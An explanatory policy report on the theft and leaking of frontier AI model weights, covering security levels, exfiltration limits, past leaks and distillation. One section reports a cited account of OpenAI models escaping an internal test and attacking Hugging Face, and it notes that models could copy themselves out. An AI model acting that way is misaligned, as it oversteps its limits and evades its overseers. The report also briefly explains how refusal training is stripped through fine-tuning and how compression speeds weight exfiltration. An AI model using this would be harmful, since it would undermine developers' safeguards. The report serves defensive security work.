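# Leaks of Frontier AI Model Weights: Cloud Duties, Criminal Law and Resilience

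## What can leak from a frontier AI developer, and why it cannot be taken back

The weights of an artificial intelligence model are the numbers set during its training. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, has billions of weights or more. The weights and the code to run them make up the working model. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep private the weights of their frontier models, which are those at or near the highest capability available at the time. Customers can use these models only by sending requests to servers the company controls. A leak occurs when a copy of the weights leaves the company's control. Whoever holds the copy can run the model without the developer's permission, knowledge or safety measures. Proposed responses include export controls, duties on cloud companies, criminal penalties for leakers and preparation for the harm a leaked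 model might do.

### Weights and the means to run them

In training, software shows the model a large amount of text, compares the model's guess at the next fragment of a word with the actual one, and adjusts each of the model's numerical weights slightly to improve later guesses. After enough repetitions, the weights hold what the model has learned about grammar, chemistry or programming. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) likens them to the knobs and dials of a machine. The comparison is fair, although nobody sets the weights by hand and an engineer can learn almost nothing from a single one.

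According to RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, a thief who has a model's weights still needs two things to use them. These are computing power for inference, which means running the trained model to get answers, and the model's architecture, which is the plan by which the computer combines the numbers. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights because it is a small piece of information that many employees have to know, and a thief might be able to work it out from the structure of the weights anyway. The main thing a thief would have to find is therefore computing power, which is one reason cloud companies figure in the policy debate.

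The file is large but manageable. A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would take up one terabyte and fit on a single drive from any electronics shop. At two bytes per weight it would take up two terabytes, which still fits on one drive. A connection of one gigabit per second would transfer the one-terabyte file in a little over two hours. Developers seldom publish the size of their frontier models, but RAND cited an estimate that put GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, in the terabytes. RAND saw some advantage in this for defenders, who have a better chance of noticing a transfer of that size than the theft of a short document. Running the model also requires loading the weights into the memory of AI chips. If each chip had 100 gigabytes of memory, the one-terabyte model would need ten chips just to store its weights.

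### Tools, know-how and outputs

Developers also have tools worth taking. These are the software they build around a model: code that trains it, code that serves it to many users at once, and the "scaffolding" that lets it run programs, search the web or work through a long task in steps. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues pointed out in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) that a model with a calculator, a search engine and a few worked examples performs much better than the same model unaided. A thief who has the weights but not the scaffolding may therefore get less out of the model, at least at first, than the developer's paying customers do.

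Know-how is knowledge of how to build and run a model, such as training methods, data recipes and hardware designs. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) explains that weights let a new owner run a model immediately, whereas know-how lets them build models, including ones that do not yet exist. The paper's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. An adversary who had obtained this method before its inventors published it would have gained no model, but could have improved every language model it trained from then on.

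A training recipe is of little use to anyone without the chips, data and engineers to follow it. Stolen know-how therefore mainly helps organisations that are already close to building a frontier model, whereas stolen weights help almost anyone who can get access to the hardware to run them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that cheap techniques a small team can apply to a finished model are an exception, and that a thief who cannot use a recipe may still sell it to someone who can.

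A model's outputs are the answers it returns to users. They leave the developer's servers by design and contain no weights, but a competitor can collect them in bulk to train a model that imitates the original, a practice called distillation.

### Expensive to build, cheap to run

Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts. The figure depends on which costs are counted. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training runs of the models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and basic research to work out what to do in the final runs. Spending has since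 grown. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, though that covers the whole company, not a single model.

Running a finished model costs very little by comparison. In 2024 RAND put the cost of inference below half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. At that rate $10,000 buys two billion tokens, or about 1.5 billion words. The reported cost of training GPT-4 was $78 million, nearly eight thousand times as much. This ratio is only rough, because the price is two years old, newer models often produce long chains of reasoning before they answer, and an operator whose chips stand idle half the day pays more per word than a company with millions of customers. But the gap would still be very wide even if the ratio were off by a factor of ten or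 a hundred.

Anderljung and colleagues concluded that far more actors have the resources to misuse a frontier model than to create one, and much of the later policy argument rests on this point. The cost of training ordinarily keeps the number of owners small. A leak removes that barrier because the developer has already paid for the training.

### How copies get out

Theft, in the narrow sense, means that an outsider, such as a criminal group or an intelligence service, breaks into the developer's network and copies the weights. In an insider leak, an employee, contractor or research partner with legitimate access passes the weights on without authorisation. Accidental exposure can happen when a storage folder has the wrong permissions. A developer may also publish its weights on purpose, as Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba have done, which makes the model open-weight.

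A model could also copy itself to a machine that its developer does not control. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) described how OpenAI's models got out of an internal test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Attacking another company's servers takes many of the same skills as self-copying, though it does not by itself put a copy of the weights there.

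Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft up to December 2025. RAND had already counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. These findings are compatible because not every leak is a theft. In the clearest case, the weights of Meta's LLaMA model spread after Meta had shared them with outside researchers, so nobody needed to break in.

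How a copy gets out matters a great deal for prevention. The threat of prison may deter an employee from leaking the weights, but it does not prevent a leak from a misconfigured server. After a leak, who has the file matters more than how it got out. If a single intelligence service has it and does not share it, that service may remain the only outside holder for years. If someone posts it on a public website, guarding particular copies no longer has any value, as RAND remarked of published models.

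### Why a copy stays out

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can update, restrict or withdraw it, and can see who is using it and for what, as Hadley (2026) explained in *Guardrails Under Test*, a study of terrorist misuse. In a recent example from CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic discovered people using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", banned and reported the accounts, and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards.

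All of this works only if requests pass through the developer's servers. When someone else runs a copy, the developer sees no requests and has no account to ban. It also cannot limit how many questions a user asks in an hour, so usage is limited only by the number of chips the holder can obtain. If the developer corrects a flaw, its own customers get the correction, but the holder of a copy need not install it, and a malicious holder has good reason not to. The copy may also help people attack the original, since Bengio and colleagues warn that attackers can study a model they possess to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

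Leaked weights cannot be recalled because every copy of a file is as good as the first, and deleting one leaves the others intact. A court can order a holder to delete the weights, but it has no reliable way of checking that no duplicate remains. Action after a leak can still make a difference. Hosting platforms can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant barrier to casual misusers though not to motivated ones. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* likewise holds that halting downloads can slow a model's spread.

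Someone who holds leaked weights can also escape the model's safeguards. Some safeguards are separate programs that scan requests and answers for dangerous content. These stay behind on the developer's servers, or the holder switches them off. Others are in the weights, because the developer has trained the model to refuse certain requests. To undo that training, a holder writes requests that the model would refuse, pairs each with an obliging answer, and trains the model a little further on the pairs. Some developers have tried to make models resist such tampering, but the UK AI Security Institute judged that a few dozen examples and a few minutes are enough to defeat current methods. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* describes a test in which researchers were able to tamper with all 21 of the popular open-weight models they examined.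 The developers of those models knew that strangers would hold the weights. A closed model, whose developer expected to keep the weights on its own servers, seems unlikely to hold up better.

Removing harmful material from the training data is a partial exception, because people cannot readily extract knowledge that a model never learned. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, EleutherAI and the University of Oxford found that this filtering resisted malicious retraining more than ten times as well as defences that developers add after training. Bengio and colleagues caution that filtering may also remove useful abilities.

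Not every release of weights is a disaster. The freedom to run and modify a model worries security officials, but it also lets a hospital keep its patients' data on its own machines or a small company adapt a model to a neglected language. CBS News reported that Hugging Face turned to open-weight models to investigate the attack on its servers because the safeguards on advanced closed models had misclassified the investigation as an attack. The harm from a copy that cannot be recalled depends on what the model can do and who wants it.

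### Who would want stolen weights

*Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post by Banerjee labelled "hastily written", gives a useful list of motives, in which states have the strongest. A government could strip the safeguards from a stolen model and use it for mass surveillance or weapons development without a company watching. It could also steal a model that the developer uses internally but has not yet released. If that model made AI research, hypothetically, five times as fast, a country that was behind could speed up its own research by the same amount. State interest is a current concern. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relays a December 2026 Financial Times report to that effect, which Reuters could not verify.

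Criminals would want stolen weights either to run a capable model that refuses nothing or to sell. Banerjee imagines a state paying $100 million or more for frontier weights but doubts that price, since few countries would be buyers and open-weight models of nearly the same quality may be free. A rival company would learn the model's architecture but, in Banerjee's view, not much else about how the developer built it, unless the developer had trained it on internal documents that the thief could extract.

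Activists might publish the weights because they believe everyone should have them. Banerjee thinks this very unlikely, because even weak attackers would have to be able to break into a leading laboratory. That reason seems insufficient, since an employee with the same convictions would not have to break in. This motive would also spread the model furthest. A state that had stolen a model would probably keep it to itself, if only to avoid the diplomatic consequences of being found out.

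Money is a weaker motive for stealing a model than it first appears, because a thief who offered the model to the public would compete against a developer with far more chips and lower costs per answer. The developer could also release a better model. It could recognise the stolen one, for example by having trained it to react to a secret phrase and then typing that phrase into the thief's service. These obstacles would matter less to a clandestine service, whose customers would be paying for a model that does not refuse requests and might accept a higher price.

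### The proliferation problem in 2023

Much of this reasoning goes back to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues that is now a historical document. It argued that frontier models were hard to regulate because dangerous abilities can appear without warning, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a deployed model, and models spread through open release, reproduction by others or theft. Because these difficulties compound one another, a developer may discover how important it was to contain a model only after somebody has published, reproduced or stolen it.

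As evidence they gave a short list of cases, which they warned were not necessarily typical. Users posted LLaMA's weights on several websites within about a week of its announcement. DeepMind had a language model better than OpenAI's GPT-3 some seven months after GPT-3 appeared. Researchers at Stanford imitated ChatGPT within about three months for less than $600. An open copy of DeepMind's protein-folding system AlphaFold 2 took two years. LLaMA was the only case in which weights escaped against the developer's terms. In the other cases, capabilities spread through imitation and independent work, which perfect security for the weights would not have stopped. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, took this point further and expected small, cheap and easily hidden models to undermine rules that apply only to the largest ones.

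In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues did not think that existing models had abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety on a large scale. Bengio and colleagues record that by 2025 several companies were adding safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The cost of creating a leading model has also risen roughly tenfold from the tens of millions of dollars given in the 2023 paper. Fewer groups can now afford to build one, and the best equipped of those who cannot have a stronger reason to steal one.

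## How model weights are stolen or leaked, and what security can prevent

A developer keeps many copies of a frontier model's weights, and the people who can reach them change as the model moves from training into use. RAND lists five settings where weights need protection: training, research on the trained model, internal use, public use over the internet, and installation on another organisation's machines. An attacker needs only one complete copy, so closely guarding the training cluster does little good if somebody has left a backup on a less secure server.

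### From checkpoint to customer

A training run can occupy thousands of chips for months, and some of them will fail along the way. To avoid losing the work when that happens, the training software regularly saves a checkpoint, a snapshot of the weights at that moment. The last checkpoint is the trained model, and the ones shortly before it are nearly as good. The engineers who run the training and the administrators of the storage system can normally access these files. If the developer rents its computers, the cloud provider's staff maintain the machines and drives that hold the files.

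Researchers then train the model further, test it for dangerous abilities and study how it arrives at its answers. RAND points out that most uses of the weights do not require free access to the whole file. Researchers can send the model questions, and they can submit retraining jobs to a system that runs them. But direct access is convenient, and if a laboratory grants it widely, anyone who steals one researcher's password may be able to copy the weights.

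To serve customers, the developer loads copies of the weights onto many servers, which may be in several data centres. These servers have to be reachable from the internet at all hours, which limits how far the developer can isolate them. Customers see only the model's answers, but the server holds a readable copy of the weights in memory while it is working. The weights may be encrypted on the drive, but chips ordinarily calculate with unencrypted numbers. The developer's operations staff have some access to these servers, as do some of the cloud provider's employees, who may be able to enter the building, open the machine or administer the software that runs underneath the developer's own.

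Cloud providers add the risk of theft by their own staff, but they reduce some other risks. Their data centres have guards, access logs and modern equipment that a young company would struggle to match, and RAND counts them among the basic protections. An employee who steals an encrypted drive cannot read it without the key. The danger from the provider's staff therefore depends on who holds the keys and whether anyone can read the memory of a running machine.

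Sometimes the developer gives a copy of the weights to a customer or research partner, who runs it elsewhere. The developer's defences don't protect that copy, so its safety depends on the recipient's security and honesty. The two best-known leaks of leading models began with copies held by outsiders.

### Attackers and attacks

For a 2024 study, RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and compiled 38 ways of stealing weights, which it sorted into nine groups. Four are familiar from general computer security: running unauthorised code, misusing a login, breaking the system that controls access, and bypassing that system, for instance by finding a less secure copy. A fifth is particular to AI and includes exploiting flaws in machine-learning software and trying to reconstruct or imitate a model from its answers. The other four are eavesdropping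 and access to isolated networks; physical entry; compromised suppliers; and exploiting people, for instance by bribing or extorting them or placing a spy among job candidates.

Most of these attacks have happened to real organisations, though the target was usually something other than model weights. The breach of LastPass, a company that stores customers' passwords, started with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. The software's maker had released a fix more than two years earlier. A developer can spend heavily on securing its data centre and still be exposed in this way, because strong defences against one group of attacks do not make up for weak defences against another.

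The experts also estimated how likely each of five classes of attacker would be to carry out each attack against an ordinary technology company with basic security. They judged that eight of the 38 attacks were probably beyond amateurs, criminals and insiders but feasible for states. Their estimates were fairly close for the weaker attackers but varied a good deal for states. Most agreed that insiders were a serious risk.

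RAND then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, one for each class of attacker. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers the system should withstand | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Login with more than a password, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks of moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, managed encryption keys, outside security reviews |
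| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist organisations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Restricted interfaces to the weights, approval by several people, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, limits on outgoing data built into hardware, encryption during use, four independent layers |
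| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely separate network except for public service, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

A system at any of the first four levels can "likely" thwart its attackers, but the definition of SL5 is weaker, saying only that a system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. The last two classes, standard and top-priority operations, also differ greatly in scale. A leading state can mount more than 100 standard operations a year but only a handful of top-priority ones. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, compare a top-priority operation to 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

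A single scale hides some differences. SL3 groups criminal gangs with disgruntled employees because defending against either costs about the same, but the measures only partly overlap, so a company could defend well against one and poorly against the other. The lists of measures also rest on expert judgement. Some interviewees thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The levels are more useful for comparing companies and setting targets than for predicting whether a particular attack would succeed.

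### Fewer copies, fewer people

The simplest defence is to keep track of every copy of the weights. At SL2, a developer monitors the copies across its network and confines them to a limited number of controlled systems. Many other defences depend on this, because a company cannot guard or log access to a file it has forgotten about.

The next step is to reduce the number of people who can reach those copies. Some interviewees insisted that a developer could not secure its weights without cutting that number to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. A company that relies on quick experiments by hundreds of researchers has reason to resist it. RAND proposes giving most of them an interface that lets them use the model but makes copying it difficult. Many more people can then work with the model than could take its weights, although the interface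 itself has to be secure.

For staff who still need access, two-person approval means that a second authorised person must agree before anyone can export the weights or change the systems that protect them. This stops a disgruntled employee acting alone and hinders an outsider who has stolen one employee's login. It is weaker if the two people conspire, or if the second approves every request without reading it. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues applies the rule to rooms as well as computers, so that nobody would be alone with the most sensitive equipment. It would also sort staff into five tiers, with stricter vetting and monitoring for those who work closer to the weights.

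### Encryption during use

Ordinary encryption protects weights on a drive or in transit, while confidential computing is meant to protect them when the model is running. The processor sets aside a protected area, decrypts the weights only there, and blocks the rest of the machine from reading them, including software run by the machine's administrator. Before the developer releases the decryption key, the hardware supplies cryptographic evidence of which software it is running. If this works, a cloud provider can operate the server without being able to read the weights on it.

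In mid-2024 the experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step for protecting weights, though RAND judged that it was not yet ready for production. The hardware has since improved but still falls short of what SL5 would require. Thiergart and colleagues noted in March 2026 that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a protected area in the server's main processor for some of their security, so they cannot shut out the rest of the machine by themselves. They also observed that makers of commercial chips do not claim that their chips can withstand physical attack. This matters because some of a cloud provider's employees have physical access to the hardware.

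Because new chips take years to design, Thiergart and colleagues urge developers to press their suppliers for these features now. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, also proposes hardware-enforced protection of weights. It describes defence against the most capable adversaries as one of the hardest problems in AI security.

### Limits on outgoing data

Someone who has reached the weights over a network still has to copy them out, and the size of the file gives the defender some time. One terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits, which takes about 2.2 hours to transfer at one gigabit per second and about 9.3 days at 10 megabits per second. A developer can therefore lengthen the theft from hours to more than a week by restricting how fast data can leave the servers that hold the weights.

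*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a thief could shrink the file by a factor of between 16 and 100, which cut the time needed from months to days in the paper's scenario. For a one-terabyte file, these factors give the following times.

| Rate at which data can leave | Full file | 16 times smaller | 100 times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
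| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 8 minutes | 80 seconds |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 14 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years | 58 days | 9.3 days |

These factors assume that the original file uses two bytes for each weight. Many developers already store their models more compactly to save money, so a thief would gain less by compressing the file further.

The evidence is also stronger for the lower compression factor than for the higher one. Brown and colleagues shrank a model of 1.5 billion weights roughly sixteenfold, and after some retraining it scored 54.9 per cent on a standard multiple-choice exam, against 56.5 per cent for the original. A model of seven billion weights did worse, falling from 70.5 to 48.5 per cent at about a tenfold reduction, although the researchers retrained it much less. For the largest reduction, 160-fold on a model of 70 billion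 weights, they measured how closely the restored weights matched the originals but did not fully test what the restored model could do. Nobody outside the leading companies can run the experiment on a current frontier model, but a developer would be unwise to rely on file size alone to prevent theft.

The study assumed that the attacker was already inside the server and had the unencrypted weights, so its results don't measure how hard it is to get that far. It also assumed that the defender had a 0.1 per cent chance of noticing the theft on any given day. At that rate, a ten-day theft would go unnoticed 99 per cent of the time, and a year-long one 69 per cent of the time. Slowing the transfer helps much more when the defender is more likely to notice it. If the daily chance of detection were five per cent, a ten-day theft would go unnoticed 60 per cent of the time, and a year-long one would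 almost certainly be noticed.

Brown and colleagues call upload limits one of the most straightforward and effective defences. But a popular service has to send out a great deal of data anyway. On their assumptions, sending ten pages of text a day to each of 100 million people takes about three terabytes daily, nearly the size of the model in their scenario, so a limit on the service as a whole would achieve little. If a thousand servers shared the work equally, however, each would need to send only three gigabytes a day, and with that limit a thief would take about 11 months to get one terabyte out of a single server. Images, voice and video need far more capacity, so Brown and colleagues suggest separating the servers that hold a language model's weights from those that assemble the finished output for users. The limit on the servers holding the weights can then stay low.

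The experts RAND consulted disagreed heatedly about limits on output. Some regarded them as extremely useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. A complementary approach is to check that the answers leaving a server came from the model, which makes it harder to hide other data among them. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes such a scheme, intended to lengthen the time a covert theft takes from minutes or hours to days or years, and to help a developer move from SL3 to SL4.

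Brown and colleagues also tested changes to the weights themselves. Training a model to resist compression made its weights only three to ten per cent harder to compress. They also altered the weights at intervals, without changing the model's behaviour, so that pieces stolen at different times would not fit together. An attacker could easily undo this for a single layer, but recovering a whole model appeared to be much harder.

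The third change was a watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights that records when and where the developer made a particular copy. It took a tenth of a second to compute on one chip and survived further training of the model. Brown and colleagues considered it the most promising of the three changes, but they did not test it against someone trying to remove it. A watermark can help the developer prove that a model is stolen, find the server it came from or take the thief to court, but it cannot prevent the theft.

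### The leaks of LLaMA and Miqu

In February 2023, Meta released the weights of its language model LLaMA to selected outsiders. According to Vice, these were researchers, government officials and members of civil society. CyberScoop reported that Meta decided on applications case by case.

In early March a user of 4chan, an anonymous message board, posted a link to a torrent of the model. People who download a file by torrent also pass pieces of it on to others, so there is no central server to shut down. The model spread quickly. Someone asked Meta, through the model's official page on the code-sharing site GitHub, to add the torrent to the download instructions. Meta did not deny the leak and defended its policy of sharing models with researchers. Vice described it as the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public.

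On 20 March Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice about material that it said hosted the model or helped people to download it. GitHub applied the notice to 403 linked code repositories. The takedown was quick, but it could not remove the torrents or the copies on people's own computers. In June the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023) asked Meta how it had assessed the risk of releasing LLaMA and how it was responding to the model's "unrestrained availability". The takedowns had evidently made the model somewhat harder to find, but it was still widely available.

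In the second leak, in January 2024, a model from the French company Mistral appeared online under the name "Miqu". Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak and attributed it to an employee of a customer with early access. Press reports at the time described the model's performance as close to GPT-4's. It is debatable whether that made it one of the most capable models of its day, which may be why RAND counted it only as an arguable case.

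Meta and Mistral had both given the weights to outsiders, so better firewalls at either company would not have stopped the leaks. Sharing the models only through a controlled interface would have helped, but it would also have removed much of the freedom that made the weights useful to researchers and customers.

### Confirmed thefts

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed public case of weight theft up to December 2025. Neither leak contradicts this, because both were disclosures, not thefts. No case appears to have become public since then. Hugging Face suffered an intrusion in July 2026, which its chief executive called "very weird and unprecedented" in CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack* (2026), but it is not known to have involved the theft of frontier weights.

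The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that none has occurred. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that most of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. Such intruders typically remain undiscovered for years. A state that stole a model would have strong reasons to keep quiet, and a company that discovered the theft might prefer to as well. It is also possible that few attackers have made a serious attempt yet, particularly while they can download open-weight models about a year behind the frontier for free. But Bengio and colleagues record other intrusions at leading AI companies, including one into Microsoft's email systems, so capable attackers can breach these companies.

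### Are a cloud provider's staff insiders?

The dispute over Anthropic's security commitments shows how much their scope can depend on the definition of an insider. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company promises for increasingly capable models. The May 2025 version included Anthropic's own security standard, ASL-3, which is distinct from RAND's SL3. Under ASL-3, Anthropic committed to being "highly protected" against most attempts to steal weights by attackers including criminal groups, corporate espionage teams and its own employees. The commitment excluded "sophisticated" insiders, meaning those who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights.

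Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued there that Anthropic was not keeping this promise. Claude runs in data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with Anthropic. He reasoned that if a senior executive at one of these companies approved the theft, its espionage team would have almost unlimited physical access to machines that held the weights. The policy included corporate espionage teams in its list of attackers and made no exception for teams at Anthropic's suppliers.

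Jason Clinton, a security executive at Anthropic, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its deployments, including those in the cloud. He said he could not discuss particular partnerships. Habryka accepted that Anthropic would be meeting its commitment if it was confident that none of the providers could extract the weights, even with their executives' support. Clinton answered that the May update had dealt with the concern by excluding sophisticated insiders.

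Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, took the same view of the update. He argued that people with authorised access pose much the same security problem whoever employs them, citing an American government definition of insider threats. His main worry about models that capable was that individuals or small groups of terrorists would obtain them, and he did not think theft by a cloud company added much to the risk.

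Habryka objected that this reading stretched the word "insider" far beyond its usual meaning. He estimated that it would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from Anthropic's promise, when he and others he had consulted had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at the partner companies had authorised access to the weights. Habryka pointed out that the policy's wording was about access to the systems that process the weights, a broader category that includes people with physical access to the machines. Karnofsky acknowledged that he had been thinking of authorised access to the weights themselves and did not know why the policy used the other wording. He said he would press for a clearer version.

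Habryka has the better case on the wording. The policy's list of attackers refers to "internal employees", and few readers would take that to include an executive at Amazon. The practical risk is harder to judge. Habryka estimated a chance of about six per cent that any of the three companies would consider such a theft worth attempting within a year. The entrepreneur Max Hodak, who argued with him on Twitter, thought even that far too high, because the theft would be a serious crime and its discovery would do the company lasting damage. But they were arguing about a decision by a company's leadership. A single technician whom a foreign intelligence service has bribed or blackmailed does not need an executive's approval and has much less to lose than Microsoft.

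Outsiders also cannot easily check Clinton's assurance. A company has good reasons not to publish details of its defences, but those who rely on its promise cannot tell how it deals with the physical attacks that chipmakers do not claim their commercial chips can resist. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, so the exchange concerns the earlier version. The problem still applies to every developer that rents its servers, and it is one reason for proposals to place security duties directly on cloud companies.

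### The levels that developers claim

As of October 2026, no leading developer appears to have publicly claimed to meet SL4 or SL5. The public commitments most comparable to the scale are nearer SL3. Bengio and colleagues found that some developers had committed to securing their weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, while others had made no public security commitments. A commitment is also weaker evidence than an independent inspection. A few jurisdictions have begun to require some safety practices by law, but most remain voluntary.

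In 2024 RAND said that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from frontier laboratories, is now trying to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. It wants laboratories to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to do so, though it does not expect them to operate at that level all the time. This means starting early on anything that takes years, such as buildings and chips.

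The group's draft standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, would place the weights in isolated enclaves within a network that has no outside connections. Each enclave would have to fit inside a single facility, and a physical limit on its connection would stop the weights from leaving over the network even if every other defence failed. Larger transfers would travel on encrypted drives. These restrictions could make it impossible to train one model across several distant sites with current methods. The draft also leaves open whether a private company, which lacks a government's legal powers and classified information, can vet its staff well enough to keep out a foreign agent.

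The draft concentrates on models for a company's internal research, and the problem of protecting models that serve the public is still unsolved. A model that millions of people use must run on machines with some connection to the outside world. RAND exempted such models from its requirement of complete isolation and called for more research into how to protect them. Until that research succeeds, developers will have to accept a greater risk of theft by the most capable states for the models they sell to the public than for those they use only internally.

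## How tools, know-how and model behaviour leak

Even if a developer's weights never leak, much of the work that went into them can. Employees remember methods, documents leak, and customers can train a rival model on the answers they receive. Limits on outgoing data rarely help, because the amounts are so small. A limit of 100 kilobits per second would make copying a terabyte of weights take years, but a 50-kilobyte description of a training method would still get out in four seconds.

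### Staff, papers and suppliers

The most ordinary route is a change of job. An engineer who moves to another laboratory has to leave the documents behind but still remembers which mixtures of data helped and which promising ideas failed. Knowing what failed may be as useful as knowing what worked. OpenAI used far more computing in 2024 on experiments and other preparatory work than on its final training runs, and a recruit who already knows the results can save a new employer some of that computing. The saving is hard to estimate because a team usually has to repeat some experiments with its own data and chips.

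Documents are more useful than memory because they are exact. In 2024, US prosecutors charged the Google engineer Linwei Ding, accusing him of uploading 500 files, many containing trade secrets, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI secrets for Chinese firm*.

Developers also give know-how away by publishing it. In 2017, researchers at Google described the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's large language models, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. Authorised publication spreads capability just as effectively as a leak. Even when a paper withholds its method, competitors learn that the result is possible, which may persuade them to spend money looking for the method.

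Suppliers learn a good deal too. A company that writes training examples for a developer, or grades a model's answers, can see which skills the developer wants to teach and what it counts as a good answer. The builder of a data centre knows how the developer has arranged its hardware. Some suppliers work for several developers, so an intruder who compromised one supplier might learn about all its clients.

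### Exposed files and a hidden recorder

In March 2026 Anthropic exposed nearly 3,000 internal files because its content management system made uploaded files public by default, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026). The files included drafts of a blog post about Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic had not yet announced. The drafts described it as larger than the company's existing models, far better at programming and cybersecurity, and very expensive to run. Anthropic confirmed that it was testing a new model and called the documents early drafts.

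Nothing in The Decoder's account suggests that the files included weights or training methods. But competitors learned that a larger model had produced better results, and roughly where it was strongest, before Anthropic chose to tell them. That is useful to a company deciding whether to build a larger model of its own, though of little use to a criminal. A developer's strictest security measures might never cover this information, since few people would think to guard the system for blog posts as closely as the weights.

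In the second case, OpenAI's security staff found a thumb-sized recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco on 30 September 2026. *Here's what we know about the man* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that federal authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, on 9 October and charged him with illegally intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. He has pleaded not guilty.

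Prosecutors later alleged that the laptop of Alfozan, a Saudi national, held more than 160 hours of recordings, including at least one meeting between OpenAI and a foreign government. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, citing the Financial Times, adds that prosecutors accuse him of photographing the confidential terms of a deal with another company. They also say he searched for details of OpenAI's meetings with Saudi officials and was in contact with a Saudi minister. His lawyers say the government has produced no evidence that he acted for Saudi intelligence, and they portray him as an over-curious tinkerer.

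In late November a judge ordered his release on a $1 million bond and said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* reports that prosecutors had told the court they knew of no evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. They also said they had found trade-secret material on his computer, though an employee can hold such material without having stolen it. The court has set the trial for 20 January 2027, but the defence plans to ask for a delay.

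OpenAI said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. Recordings from the conference room could still be valuable, because OpenAI used it to discuss technical research, product plans and commercial partnerships, according to Hindustan Times' *'No spy story'*. OpenAI found the recorder by searching the room, and a camera it then installed filmed Alfozan checking behind the television, according to the complaint as described in Mint's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*. Counting copies of the weights or restricting uploads would not have revealed the recorder.

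### How distillation works

In distillation, developers use a large model, the "teacher", to train a smaller and cheaper "student". The technique is standard, and Google sells tools for it. The dispute is about companies that use a competitor's model as the teacher without permission. They can do this even if none of the competitor's employees is disloyal or careless.

The distiller first needs access to the model. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), laboratories in China get round this by paying proxy services, which open many fraudulent accounts and resell access to Claude through them. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed its distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic bans an account, the network replaces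 it.

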